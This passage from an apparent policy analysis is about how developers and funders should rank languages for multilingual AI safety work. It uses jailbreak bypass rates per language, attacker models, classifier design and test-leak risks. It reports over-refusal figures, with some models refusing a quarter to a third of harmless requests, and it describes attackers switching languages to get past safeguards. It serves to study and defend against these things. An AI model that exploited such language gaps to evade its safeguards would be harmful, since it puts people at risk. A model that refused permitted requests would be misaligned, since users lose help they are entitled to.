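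*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI, describes a newer classifier trained in 46 languages. Each language appears in both harmful and harmless examples so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a language such as Urdu as a warning sign. This should reduce how often it wrongly flags ordinary speakers. The classifier checks only requests, so it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

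#### Translating first

A developer with a good English classifier could instead translate every message into English and classify the translation. Wang and colleagues graded answers this way in their experiments, using WildGuard. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in English and translation preserves the harmful meaning 90% of the time, the combination would catch about 86%, a large improvement on running an English classifier directly on Arabic.

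Translating messages before classifying them works best against attackers who rely on translation tools, because a request that software translated into Zulu will probably translate back reasonably well. It works less well on slang and mixed languages. Translating every message also adds expense and delay, so a developer might do it only for languages in which its classifier has performed badly. The translator shouldn't be a chatbot with its own safeguards, since it might refuse to translate the requests that matter most.

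### When the order stops mattering

Some of these repairs cover so many languages that ranking the languages is a waste of time. Adding a 45th language to a training set of 44 increases the safety data by about 2%, so a developer should include every language that its model handles and that can be translated reasonably well. Account monitoring also covers every language at once, as does removing dangerous knowledge from the training data where the filter can process the documents.

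The scarce resource is then the time of native speakers, especially those who can judge answers about weapons. The developer still has to rank languages for their review, but should do so after the broad repair. In Apertus, Amharic and Yoruba had the highest bypass rates before training but were close to average afterwards. Zulu and Hausa, which had been close to average, then had the two highest. A developer who had assigned reviewers based on the earlier rates would have sent them to the wrong languages.

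Broad training also narrows the difference between a priority list based on catastrophic risk and one based on fairness, since both would start with it. The lists still differ on languages that remain poorly protected afterward, such as Zulu, where a developer concerned only with mass harm could stop sooner than one concerned with fairness.

Models that already refuse reliably have less to gain from general refusal training. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated requests in the 60-language test. For a model like that, testers' time is better spent on adversarial requests about weapons than on further refusal training.

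### Choosing a small training set

Sometimes a developer can't train in every language, for instance because native speakers have to approve all the data. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) offer a method for choosing a few. They translated one set of requests into 100 languages, ran them through the language model XLM-R, and averaged its internal activity for each language. A clustering algorithm sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They then trained a classifier on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in all, including Hindi, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.

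The groups are a reasonable first guess, but safety training may not transfer between the same languages in another model as it would in XLM-R, so a developer should compute the groups from its own model. It should also train directly in any language in which it has seen serious attempts at misuse, such as Persian, even if another language already represents that group, because direct training is safer than relying on transfer.

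After each choice, the developer should recalculate what the remaining languages would add. In the example at the start of this section, Urdu ranks second to Hindi against single-language attackers. But the Hindi project also cuts Urdu's bypass rate to 13%, which leaves much less for training in Urdu to remove. If that training could lower the rate only to 5%, Hausa would be the better second choice. Picking the top two languages from the original table would miss this, because the Hindi project already provides much of the protection the table credits to Urdu.

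### Testing transfer on languages left out

The only way to know whether a small set protects other languages is to leave some out and test them. Bansal and Mishra left out 11, among them Javanese, Hausa, Pashto and Georgian, though they tested on machine translations. A simple measure of transfer is:

transfer = (share of bypasses removed in the left-out language) / (share removed in the trained languages)

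In Apertus, training removed 89% of bypasses in the trained languages, 83% in Urdu and 22% in Zulu. Transfer was about 0.93 for Urdu and 0.24 for Zulu. This measure is unreliable for languages that had few bypasses before training, so the developer should also report bypass rates after training.

The developer should leave out whole families as well as single languages. Removing Urdu while keeping Hindi shows whether Hindi protects Urdu, but not what would happen to a language with no relative in the training set. To test that, the developer could train once without any South Asian languages, for example, and then test several of them. Small models make these extra runs practical, but results can differ between models. Zulu ended at 9.7% in Apertus and 3.2% in Olmo after similar training, so the final check has to use the model the developer plans to release.

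The test requests should be new, with the same harmless twins and comprehension checks used in any other measurement of bypass rates. If bypasses remain common and the model understands the requests, that language needs its own training data.

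## Turning the criteria into a list: a worked ranking

The closest thing to published guidance on choosing languages is the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief. It covers which languages to test rather than which to harden, but both choices raise the same questions. The Forum wants test coverage to follow risk. The considerations it lists are the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, low-resource status, threat activity in the region, and how likely attackers are to exploit weak safeguards.

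It then suggests three tiers. A few high-priority languages would get full evaluations, others would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding. Jailbreak testing would cover more languages than the other testing, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users write in.

The brief gives no weights and no rule for cases where the criteria conflict, so two developers could follow it faithfully and put Hausa in different tiers. It does call for evaluators to document their tradeoffs. Hausa has slightly more speakers than Persian, but Persian has much more text and is associated with known threat actors. Low-resource status counts both for and against a language. It is one of the Forum's reasons to cover a language, but "resource availability" helps a language into the first tier, and the third tier is for languages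 that lack it.

Variety of language families and scripts is a property of a set of languages, so a single language cannot be scored on it. It is more useful at the end, for choosing between candidates with similar scores.

### Eight languages and their inputs

The example below uses eight languages that differ in size, amount of text and known threat activity to show how much the missing weights matter. The bypass rates (p) are for Llama 3.3 70B and come from the 60-language test in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Newer models have overtaken this Meta model, but it is useful here because its rates differ clearly between languages. The speaker numbers come from a single 2026 count that includes second-language speakers.

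| Language | Speakers (millions) | p | u (guess) | w (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 | 8.0% | 1 | 40% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,183 | 5.0% | 0.95 | 25% |
| Hindi | 611 | 5.6% | 0.9 | 4% |
| Bengali | 274 | 14.0% | 0.8 | 3% |
| Russian | 210 | 4.4% | 0.95 | 15% |
| Hausa | 94 | 11.0% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Persian | 82 | 5.1% | 0.9 | 10% |
| Yoruba | 53 | 16.0% | 0.4 | 1% |

The last two columns are guesses. Nobody has measured u, how useful a harmful answer is compared with one in English, or w, the share of single-language attackers who use each language. The guesses for u assume that answers are worse in languages with less text. The guesses for w assign most attackers to the languages that appear in threat reports, plus English, which the reports probably undercount.

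The bypass rates are measured, but they cover every kind of harm in the test. Of the 200 requests, 28 concern chemical or biological weapons and 40 concern cybercrime. Llama's average bypass rate across languages was 5.5% for the first group and 7.7% for the second, so its overall rate is a tolerable substitute for its rate on these requests. The overall rate is a poor substitute for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which gave harmful answers to 11.6% of requests for misinformation but only 1.3% of those about chemical and biological weapons. The Forum asks evaluators to report results by language and by harm category. A developer making this list for actual use would need results broken down by harm category within each language.

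### The four lists

Each list ranks the languages by a different score:

- Catastrophic risk, single-language attackers: w × p × u
- Catastrophic risk, language-switching attackers: p × u
- Fairness by speakers: number of speakers × p
- Fairness with equal weight per language: p alone

The two fairness scores use the speaker-weight formula at its two extremes, with a target of no harmful answers. All four scores assume that, in every language, a repair costs the same and removes the same share of harmful answers.

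For Bengali, p × u is 14.0 × 0.8 = 11.2. Multiplying that by Bengali's 3% share of single-language attackers gives 0.34. For fairness, 274 million speakers times 14.0% gives 38 million, which is a weight, not a count of people harmed. The next table gives every score, with each language's rank in brackets.

| Language | Single-language attackers | Switching attackers | Speakers | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
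| English | 3.20 (1) | 8.0 (2) | 119 (1) | 8.0 (4) |
| Chinese | 1.19 (2) | 4.8 (6) | 59 (2) | 5.0 (7) |
| Hindi | 0.20 (6) | 5.0 (5) | 34 (4) | 5.6 (5) |
| Bengali | 0.34 (5) | 11.2 (1) | 38 (3) | 14.0 (2) |
| Russian | 0.63 (3) | 4.2 (8) | 9.2 (6) | 4.4 (8) |
| Hausa | 0.11 (7) | 5.5 (4) | 10.3 (5) | 11.0 (3) |
| Persian | 0.46 (4) | 4.6 (7) | 4.2 (8) | 5.1 (6) |
| Yoruba | 0.06 (8) | 6.4 (3) | 8.5 (7) | 16.0 (1) |

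Yoruba is first on one list and last on another, with the same bypass rate in both.

### How closely the lists agree

Rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For eight languages the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / 504

Between the switching list and the equal-weight list, English and Yoruba each move two places, four languages move one, and two don't move. The squares of these moves add up to 12, so the rank correlation is 1 − 72/504, or 0.86.

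| Pair of lists | Rank correlation | Languages shared in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Switching attackers and equal weight | 0.86 | 2 (Bengali, Yoruba) |
| Single-language attackers and speakers | 0.55 | 2 (English, Chinese) |
| Switching attackers and speakers | 0.48 | 2 (English, Bengali) |
| Speakers and equal weight | 0.00 | 1 (Bengali) |
| Single-language and switching attackers | −0.21 | 1 (English) |
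| Single-language attackers and equal weight | −0.64 | 0 |

Each catastrophic-risk list agrees more with one of the fairness lists than with the other catastrophic-risk list, and the two fairness lists are unrelated. So whether a risk-based list differs from a fairness-based one depends on which attackers the developer fears and which idea of fairness it holds. Someone worried about attackers who switch languages could work from almost the same list as someone who wants equal standing for every language, but someone worried about single-language attackers would disagree with nearly all of that list.

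The lists agree partly by construction, because every score contains p. They differ because each score multiplies p by different factors. The switching list and the equal-weight list differ only in u, so they would be identical if harmful answers were equally useful in all eight languages.

The single-language list and the speaker list differ mainly because the guesses for w don't follow population. Those guesses give Russian and Persian 25% of the attackers, but the two languages have 7% of the speakers. If attackers used each language in proportion to its number of speakers, the correlation between the two lists would rise from 0.55 to 0.93. The case for ranking languages by catastrophic risk rather than by number of speakers therefore depends on evidence about threat actors, which is among the weakest evidence a developer has.

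### When the weakest languages are not the neglected ones

In Llama 3.3, the three weakest of the eight languages are Yoruba, Bengali and Hausa, which are also the three with the least text. That coincidence brings the switching list and the equal-weight list together. It doesn't hold for every model. With the same guesses and the bypass rates of two other models from the same study, the top three become:

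| Model | Single-language attackers | Switching attackers | Speakers | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | English, Chinese, Russian | Bengali, English, Yoruba | English, Chinese, Bengali | Yoruba, Bengali, Hausa |
| Gemma 4 31B | English, Chinese, Russian | English, Chinese, Hindi | English, Chinese, Hindi | English, Hausa, Chinese |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Persian, Russian, Chinese | Bengali, Hindi, Persian | Hindi, Bengali, Chinese | Bengali, Hausa, Hindi |

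Gemma's safeguards are weakest in English, at 6.0%. English comes first on all four of its lists, and Chinese is in the top three on all four. Gemma's lists have the same starting point, but for the opposite reason to Llama's, because Gemma's weak languages are the best served. Under a rule of equal weight per language, a developer would therefore spend first on English, which is odd because people adopt that rule to help neglected communities. The same would happen with Grok, which also failed most often in English in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

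Gemma's lists differ further down. The correlation between the switching-attacker and equal-weight lists falls to 0.52 because Hausa is second on one and fifth on the other. Gemma's highest bypass rate among the eight languages is less than twice its lowest, while the guesses for usefulness differ by a factor of 2.5, so usefulness affects the switching-attacker list more than bypass rates do. In Llama, bypass rates differ by a factor of 3.6 and have more effect than usefulness. As a rule of thumb, the two lists will agree when bypass rates vary more between languages than usefulness does.

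Bypass rates can greatly change a ranking based on threat actors. Olmo's rate was 14.8% in Persian and 0.2% in English. With Olmo's rates included, Persian rises from fourth to first on the single-language list, and English drops to seventh even though it accounts for 40% of the attackers.

A neglected language can also look well protected only because the model fails to understand the request, as Malik and colleagues found. Its place on all four lists could change once the model learned to read it.

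Ranking is also difficult when a model is well protected in every language. Qwen3.5-27B had a bypass rate of 1.2% or less in every language on this test. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the seven languages tested. If p is the same in every language, the equal-weight list ties them all, the speaker list ranks them only by number of speakers, and the catastrophic-risk lists depend entirely on w and u. Better safeguards therefore make the ranking more dependent on guesses, at least until the developer finds harder requests for which bypass rates differ between languages again.

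### Which positions survive

The guesses for w could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and those for u by 0.2. This table shows where each language could rank on each catastrophic-risk list for Llama if its guess alone were off by that much in either direction.

| Language | Single-language list, w halved or doubled | Switching list, u lower or higher by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 2 (u is 1 by definition) |
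| Chinese | 2–3 | 6–8 |
| Russian | 2–5 | 8 |
| Persian | 3–5 | 5–8 |
| Bengali | 3–6 | 1 |
| Hindi | 5–7 | 4–8 |
| Hausa | 6–8 | 3–8 |
| Yoruba | 7–8 | 2–8 |

On the single-language list, English stays first and Chinese stays in the top three, but the order of Russian, Persian and Bengali is uncertain. On the switching list, Bengali would stay first even if its answers were only 0.6 times as useful as English ones. Yoruba could be second or last. To overtake Bengali, its answers would have to be more than 0.7 times as useful as English ones, and nobody has run the trial needed to measure this.

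Published rankings of countries can also change with the weights. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries on how responsibly they govern and use AI, reports that its ranks are sensitive to the weights and to how it combines scores, particularly in the middle of the table. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) reexamined an AI ranking by the news company Tortoise and found that a small change to two of the weights made Canada and South Korea swap places. A swap like this matters more in a ranking of languages, because a developer with money for only three has to choose between the third and the fourth.

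Changing the test changes the ranking more than changing the guesses does. *How I Aligned Your Model* also ran a second set of 500 requests, mostly longer and more deceptively framed. On that set, Llama's bypass rate rose from 5.0% to 12.2% in Chinese and fell from 14.0% to 6.8% in Bengali. It rose to 11.9% in English and 6.6% in Hindi. With the same guesses for u, Bengali would drop from first to last of these four languages for switching attackers, and Chinese would be almost level with English.

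Neither set of requests is right for this ranking. The second is closer to what a determined attacker would write, but only one of its 500 requests is about biochemical misuse, while 112 are about erotic content. The first covers weapons better, but its requests are plainer. Atil and colleagues also found that the order of languages changed with the style of attack, so this reversal is probably not peculiar to one dataset. I would trust Bengali's place near the top only if it also ranked there on adversarial requests about weapons.

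The fairness lists change less. When the researchers replaced generic details in the first set with local ones, Llama's rate rose to 19.9% in Hausa and 17.9% in Yoruba and fell to 9.8% in Bengali. The order changed, but these three stayed well above the other languages with a result (English had no local version), none of which exceeded 3%. The speaker list also changes if it counts only first-language speakers. English falls from first to third because most people who speak it learned it later, and Chinese and Bengali move up to first and second, so the top three are still the same languages.

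Bengali also ranks in the top three at any sensible setting of the speaker weight. It is third if every speaker counts equally, and second if every language counts equally or the weight is set halfway between. That makes it a safer choice on fairness grounds than Yoruba, which ranks first at one extreme and seventh at the other.

### Adding up points

Many developers would instead score each language on each of the Forum's criteria, weight the criteria, and add up the weighted scores. This method is easy to explain to a committee, but it has two faults.

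The first is double counting. Suppose a developer scales speakers, threat activity and bypass rate from 0 to 1 across the eight languages and adds them with equal weights. It then adds low-resource status as a fourth criterion, with 1 for Bengali, Hausa and Yoruba, 0.5 for Hindi and Persian, and 0 for the rest. For Llama the totals are:

| Language | Three criteria | With low-resource status |
|---|---|---|
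| English | 2.31 (1) | 2.31 (1) |
| Chinese | 1.45 (2) | 1.45 (5) |
| Bengali | 1.03 (3) | 2.03 (2) |
| Yoruba | 1.00 (4) | 2.00 (3) |
| Hausa | 0.62 (5) | 1.62 (4) |
| Hindi | 0.57 (6) | 1.07 (6) |
| Russian | 0.47 (7) | 0.47 (8) |
| Persian | 0.31 (8) | 0.81 (7) |

Chinese falls from second to fifth even though nothing about its safeguards, speakers or attackers has changed. Low-resource status and bypass rate correlate at 0.81 across these eight languages, so the fourth criterion mostly repeats the third. A developer who meant to give safeguard weakness a quarter of the weight would in effect give it close to half. The Forum's list has a similar overlap, because low-resource status is one of the reasons to expect attackers to exploit weak coverage.

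For Gemma the same correlation is −0.21. Here the fourth criterion works against the bypass rate rather than repeating it, because it adds points to Bengali and Yoruba, whose safeguards held better than the English ones. In either case the developer should drop low-resource status once it has measured p. The status is a reasonable substitute for p in a language nobody has tested. It can also represent past neglect, if the developer thinks neglect is a reason to act in its own right, but then the developer should put it on a fairness list and say so.

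The paper *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes a measure of each criterion's importance that accounts for these correlations, instead of relying on the nominal weights. As a cruder test, the developer can leave out one criterion at a time and count how many places the languages move. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* uses this test on countries and reports that removing its indicator for cultural and linguistic diversity shifted them by 30 places in total. Leaving out low-resource status in the table above shifts the eight languages by a total of eight places, including three for Chinese.

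Its other fault is that a language with nothing to repair can still rank high because it scores well on another criterion. With Olmo's bypass rates and the first three criteria, English comes first with 2.0 points, ahead of Chinese with 1.5, even though Olmo gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of English requests. English wins on speakers and attackers alone, so the developer would assign its best people to a problem that barely exists. Multiplying avoids this, since a bypass rate near zero brings the whole score near zero. But it also means one badly guessed input can push a language far down the list, which is a good reason not to enter a zero for threat activity just because no report mentions the language.

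### A minimum standard for every language

This ranking omits Japanese and Nepali, which had bypass rates of 14.5% and 15.7% in the same table of results for Llama. If Japanese answers are about 0.95 times as useful as English ones, which is another guess, then p × u for Japanese is 13.8, above Bengali's 11.2. A developer who worked down the switching list and halved the rates in Bengali, English and Yoruba would cut the highest score among the eight languages from 11.2 to 5.6, but this wouldn't hinder attackers who switch languages, because they would already be using Japanese.

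Looking for low-resource languages would not have led the developer to Japanese either. Japanese has a great deal of text, while Llama's rate was only 2.9% in Maltese and 1.4% in Tagalog, which have much less.

The alternative is to hold every language to the same maximum bypass rate. If the developer set it at 8%, Llama's English rate, about 15 of the other 59 languages tested would fail. Roughly a dozen of those are outside the eight above, including Korean, Turkish, Greek, Urdu and Welsh.

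For switching attackers this is the natural goal, since the only figure that matters to them is the highest one left. The ceiling can then apply to p × u, which allows a higher bypass rate where answers are less useful. Someone who wants equal protection would apply it to p. The difference is large for some languages:

| Language | p now | Limit if p × u may not exceed 8 | Limit for equal protection |
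|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 14.5% | 8.4% | 8% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 10% | 8% |
| Hausa | 11.0% | 16% | 8% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 20% | 8% |

Hausa and Yoruba already meet the catastrophic-risk standard, but Yoruba's rate has to halve to meet the fairness standard. Yoruba passes the catastrophic-risk standard only on the guess that its answers are 0.4 times as useful as English ones (u = 0.4). If u were above 0.5, Yoruba would fail both standards. Since u is very uncertain and can rise quickly with a new model, it seems wiser to use the fairness standard for both purposes wherever that takes only modest extra work, as it often will after broad training in many languages at once.

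A ceiling on harmful answers also needs a limit on over-refusal, because a developer could otherwise meet the ceiling in every language by making the model refuse so many harmless requests that it becomes useless. Llama gave harmful answers to 0.4% of requests in Dutch, the best result of any language, but refused 27.8% of harmless ones. The open model GPT-OSS-20B would pass almost any ceiling in every language, but it refused 36.3% of harmless requests in English and 27.5% in Yoruba.

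A model that meets the standard can still be bypassed. Each of the 200 requests was tested in roughly 870 versions across all the languages. Qwen3.5-27B's average bypass rate was 0.4%, yet 42% of the requests got through in at least one version. For Llama, every request did. Few attackers would try 870 versions by hand, but software could. The Forum is therefore right to want adversarial testing in more languages than the other evaluations cover, and the standard should limit how many requests succeed in any version as well as the average bypass rate.

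A minimum standard can't help much against single-language attackers. By the guesses above, 90% of them use English, Chinese, Russian or Persian, and in Llama all four languages are already at or below 8%. Bringing Nepali down to the standard would not affect those attackers. They are the reason to work more thoroughly on a few languages, with native-speaking experts writing attacks about weapons and grading the answers, and a ranking makes sense for choosing those languages.

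The two approaches suit different purposes. The standard serves people who want equal protection and limits what attackers can gain by switching languages. It should come first because cheap, broad repairs can achieve most of it. The Forum places its safety floor in the third tier, for low-resource languages, but the Japanese result is a reason to apply that floor to all three tiers.

The ranking then determines which languages get experts. For Llama, English and Chinese are the clear choices, since they lead both the single-language list and the speaker list and hold their places when the guesses change. Third place is a judgment call among Russian, Persian and Bengali. Russian and Persian have the known threat actors, but Bengali has more speakers than either and a far higher bypass rate on one of the two tests. Bengali would also add a South Asian language to a set that otherwise has none,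 so the Forum's preference for variety can reasonably break the tie in its favor.

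## Dividing the work between developers and funders, and checking the list later

A funder who copied a developer's list would mostly pay for work that was going to happen anyway. English came near the top of most of the lists for Llama, for example, but developers already test English more than any other language. A funder also can't retrain a closed model, so a grant reduces risk only if the company that owns the model uses what the grant paid for. Roughly:

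value of a grant = benefit of the work × (1 − chance that developers would do it anyway) × chance that developers use the result

The figures in this table are invented:

| Language | Benefit | Chance developers do it anyway | Chance they use the funder's work | Value of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10 | 90% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Bengali | 8 | 40% | 60% | 2.9 |
| Hausa | 5 | 10% | 40% | 1.8 |
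| Kamba | 1 | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |

A developer would start with Chinese, which ranks third for the funder. But neglect alone isn't enough reason to fund work on a language. Kamba ranks last even though nobody else would pay for work on it, because models may barely function in Kamba and developers would have little use for the results.

The factor the funder can influence most is whether developers use its work. Before paying for a Hausa test set, it can ask a developer to agree to run the test and publish the results. It should also ask whether the developer would cut its own spending on Hausa in response. If so, the grant would save the company money without adding any protection.

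Open-weight models are a partial exception. Anyone can retrain them, as the ETH Zurich researchers did with Apertus, Olmo and Llama, so a funder can pay for a safer version directly. The safer version helps ordinary users, but an attacker will download the original.

### Which languages researchers study

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted the languages that safety researchers work on. They collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from the ACL conferences and workshops, which specialize in language technology. They then removed the 28% that had nothing to do with the safety of language models, which left 218:

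| Year | English only | At least one other language | Share with another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening, and in number of papers it is. English-only papers were ahead by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that covered another language didn't fall as the field grew much larger. It was 19% for the first three years together and 23% for the last two. The share across the whole field may be lower, because Yong and colleagues chose these conferences for being more linguistically diverse than the big machine learning ones.

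English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Most other languages appeared mainly in studies of many languages at once. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages. A study that broad seldom has room to examine why safeguards fail in any one language.

Risk doesn't seem to have guided these choices. About half of the English-only papers never mentioned which language they studied, which suggests that many researchers didn't think of it as a choice. Yong and colleagues also observed that testers mostly attack multilingual models in the languages in which developers have already fine-tuned them. Safeguards should work best in those languages.

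### AILuminate and its partners

MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that tests models for 12 kinds of harm. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* reports that the benchmark has text tests in English, French and, to a limited extent, Chinese. Researchers are also developing more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. They write these prompts for each culture instead of translating them, and native speakers check them.

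Politics may have helped French get added to AILuminate early. MLCommons announced the French version at the Paris AI Action Summit, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). At the time, MLCommons expected to add Chinese and Hindi later that year. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed Hindi as planned, although Hindi has far more speakers than French.

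The planned languages closely match the project's partners. These include two Korean universities, the Korea AI Safety Institute, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, IIT Madras, Microsoft Research India and the government of Singapore, where Malay and Tamil are official languages. The languages were therefore most likely chosen because staff were available to work on them, although market size could also explain Japanese and Hindi. MLCommons doesn't name Bengali, Russian or Persian among the planned languages, even though Bengali has more speakers than Korean or Japanese.

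Starting with languages where there are partners is reasonable, since adapting a test to a culture requires people who know that culture. But a funder shouldn't take the benchmark's choice of languages as a sign of where safeguards are weak.

### The New Delhi commitments

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, seven large AI companies and four Indian developers made two voluntary commitments: to share data on how people use AI, and to improve evaluations across languages and cultures. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that, under the second commitment, companies and governments are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, and may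 choose their methods.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, named no languages and no deadline when announcing the commitments, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The companies do have a date for publishing the usage data, the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The language commitment's stated aim is for AI to work well for people everywhere. A company could meet that commitment by checking whether its model answers farming questions correctly in Marathi, without sending the model a dangerous request.

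Politics is the clearest influence here. Vaishnaw presented the commitments as putting India at the forefront of a view of AI governance led by the Global South. Market size probably made it easier for companies to agree. The Asia Group lists Anthropic's first Indian office among the summit's commercial results.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the commitments but warns that they could turn into box-checking without more research, money and outside involvement. The commitments are still useful to a funder because the companies are expected to report their progress through an international transparency process, and a funder can ask them to include bypass rates for each language.

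### What Anthropic's system card leaves out

Anthropic names seven languages in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, but only for its general tests with single harmful and harmless requests. It doesn't name a language for its expert red teaming on chemical and biological weapons, its automated virology tests or its attacks on the model's cyber safeguards. This work was probably all or mostly in English, since the Forum reports that public tests of such abilities are especially concentrated in English, but Anthropic may have used other languages without saying so.

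Testing the safeguards in more languages might not cost much. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside companies that attacked the cyber safeguards, spent about 74 hours on the attacks. Repeating that in the other six languages would take about 440 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work for one person. Anthropic could easily afford this, but finding qualified native speakers would be harder.

Anthropic lists the seven languages without giving a reason, but several could explain the choice. Chinese, Russian and Korean are used by known threat actors, Hindi and Arabic have many speakers, and French and Korean are the languages of wealthy markets. Neither threats nor speaker numbers alone probably explain the list, because it omits Persian, which threat actors also use, and Spanish, which has many speakers.

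### What developers should pay for

Developers are the natural choice to pay for work that involves dangerous questions, because they can hire native-speaking experts in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity under contract, check their backgrounds and give them access to models without safeguards. They can also keep the test sets private. The Frontier Model Forum wants native speakers to write the adversarial requests as well as grade the answers, and to vary the dialect, fluency and technical knowledge, because attackers won't all write like educated professionals.

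Developers should share the cost of uplift baselines. The Forum recommends measuring what people could find by searching the web in the target language. This baseline doesn't depend on whose model is being tested, so developers can use the same control group if they agree on the tasks and conditions. If five developers each tested 100 people with a model and 100 without, they would need 1,000 participants, compared with 600 if they shared a control group.

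Developers could also share test sets through a body that holds the questions and gives each company only its scores. This would stop a developer from training its model on the questions, even by accident. The Forum thinks government AI safety institutes are well placed to bring together experts who are native speakers and provide secure facilities.

### What funders should pay for

Funders have the strongest case for paying to train people. A developer that spends a year teaching a Hausa-speaking microbiologist to evaluate AI models may lose that person to a competitor, so each company has a reason to let another pay for the training. A funder loses nothing if the person changes employers, as long as they keep doing the work.

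Open benchmarks are also worth funding for harms where publishing the questions is safe. These include bad medical advice, fraud and hate speech, which matter most to someone concerned with fairness. Bhatia and colleagues note that a health test translated from English may leave out questions about tuberculosis that people in India would ask. They describe a better approach, in which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of tests with Indian community health workers, who knew which terms people used and how long an answer they wanted.

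Regional institutes can do this work for several languages at once. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, organized a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. New money looks better spent in Africa, because Hausa and Zulu gained least when the ETH Zurich researchers trained Apertus on other languages. Bhatia and colleagues suggest organizing groups by region or by features that languages share. An institute covering Zulu and several related languages could do both.

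Funders can also pay for independent tests of closed models. Companies that offer access to researchers usually choose who gets it. Outsiders who test without an invitation risk a ban or a legal threat, so a funder should get the company's written permission before anyone sends a harmful request. Even then, tests about weapons should be left to institutes that can handle such tests securely.

### Why weapons tests are hard to extend

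Export controls can rule out the best reviewers. US law can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Many well-qualified Persian-speaking chemists are Iranian citizens, so a US developer would probably look for Persian speakers with US citizenship. It would find fewer Hausa speakers who are US citizens. The law could therefore push testing toward languages with large immigrant communities in the US, regardless of the risk in those languages.

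One solution is for an institute in each country to write and keep its own questions and send only the scores abroad. The Korea AI Safety Institute's part in *ROK-FORTRESS* shows that a national institute can help build such tests, though other countries have their own export laws.

The risk of a leak grows quickly as a developer adds languages. Suppose, for illustration, that each outside person or service that handles the test questions has a 1% chance of leaking them. An English test with three handlers then has about a 3% chance of leaking. Adding ten languages with three new handlers each raises that to about 28%.

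A developer can reduce the risk by running translation software on its own machines and showing each translator only part of the test. It could also replace the harmful words with blanks before translating, as the ETH Zurich researchers did. That works for a short request about a named substance, but less well when the whole question is technical.

Contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, is harder to notice than a leak. The model may then learn to refuse those particular requests, which makes its bypass rate look too low. On a test of knowledge, contamination makes the model look too capable. Many multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, so one leak in English can affect every version. A developer that searches its training data for the exact wording of a question won't find translations of it.

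The best check is to write new questions of similar difficulty. If the bypass rate in Bengali is 2% on the old questions and 9% on the new ones, the developer should distrust the old figure. At every release, the developer can replace part of each test set and run the old and new questions on the same model to keep results comparable over time.

### When to check the list

| When | What the developer checks | What the funder checks |
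|---|---|---|
| Before each major release | Bypass rates, over-refusal and comprehension in every language that automated tests cover | Whether the developer ran the tests that the funder paid for |
| After a change to a classifier | The same figures for the finished product | Whether the developer published them |
| After each new threat report | Whether anyone sought serious harm in a language missing from the list | Whether anyone has the skills to test that language |
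| Once a year | The whole ranking, with new questions | Whether developers now pay for the work themselves |

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models. Results by language could go in the system card, and changes to the list could go in the risk report. Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that aren't more capable than earlier ones. A developer could also skip trials in other languages for such a model, unless it has become noticeably better in one of those languages.

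At the yearly review, a language shouldn't lose its place on the list just because it has disappeared from the threat reports. The developer should also choose a few unlisted languages at random for the review, since native speakers can't test all of them. If 6 of 60 unlisted languages have a serious weakness, testing five gives a 42% chance of including at least one of them. After four reviews with different languages each time, the chance is 92%.

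### Signs that the list was wrong

One sign is that failures have moved to the next language. After a developer hardens Bengali, the average bypass rate may fall while the highest rate barely changes, so attackers who switch languages have lost very little. Averages can hide this. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed an older test of ten languages in which ChatGPT averaged 85.6 out of 100 for harmlessness and Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2. In its worst language, ChatGPT scored 62.6, while PaLM-2 scored 70.1.

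The developer may see the same movement in its logs. If serious attempts in Bengali fall from 40 a month to 10 and those in Nepali rise from 2 to 20, attackers may have switched languages. But the developer should first check whether it has become better at detecting misuse in Nepali or has more Nepali-speaking users.

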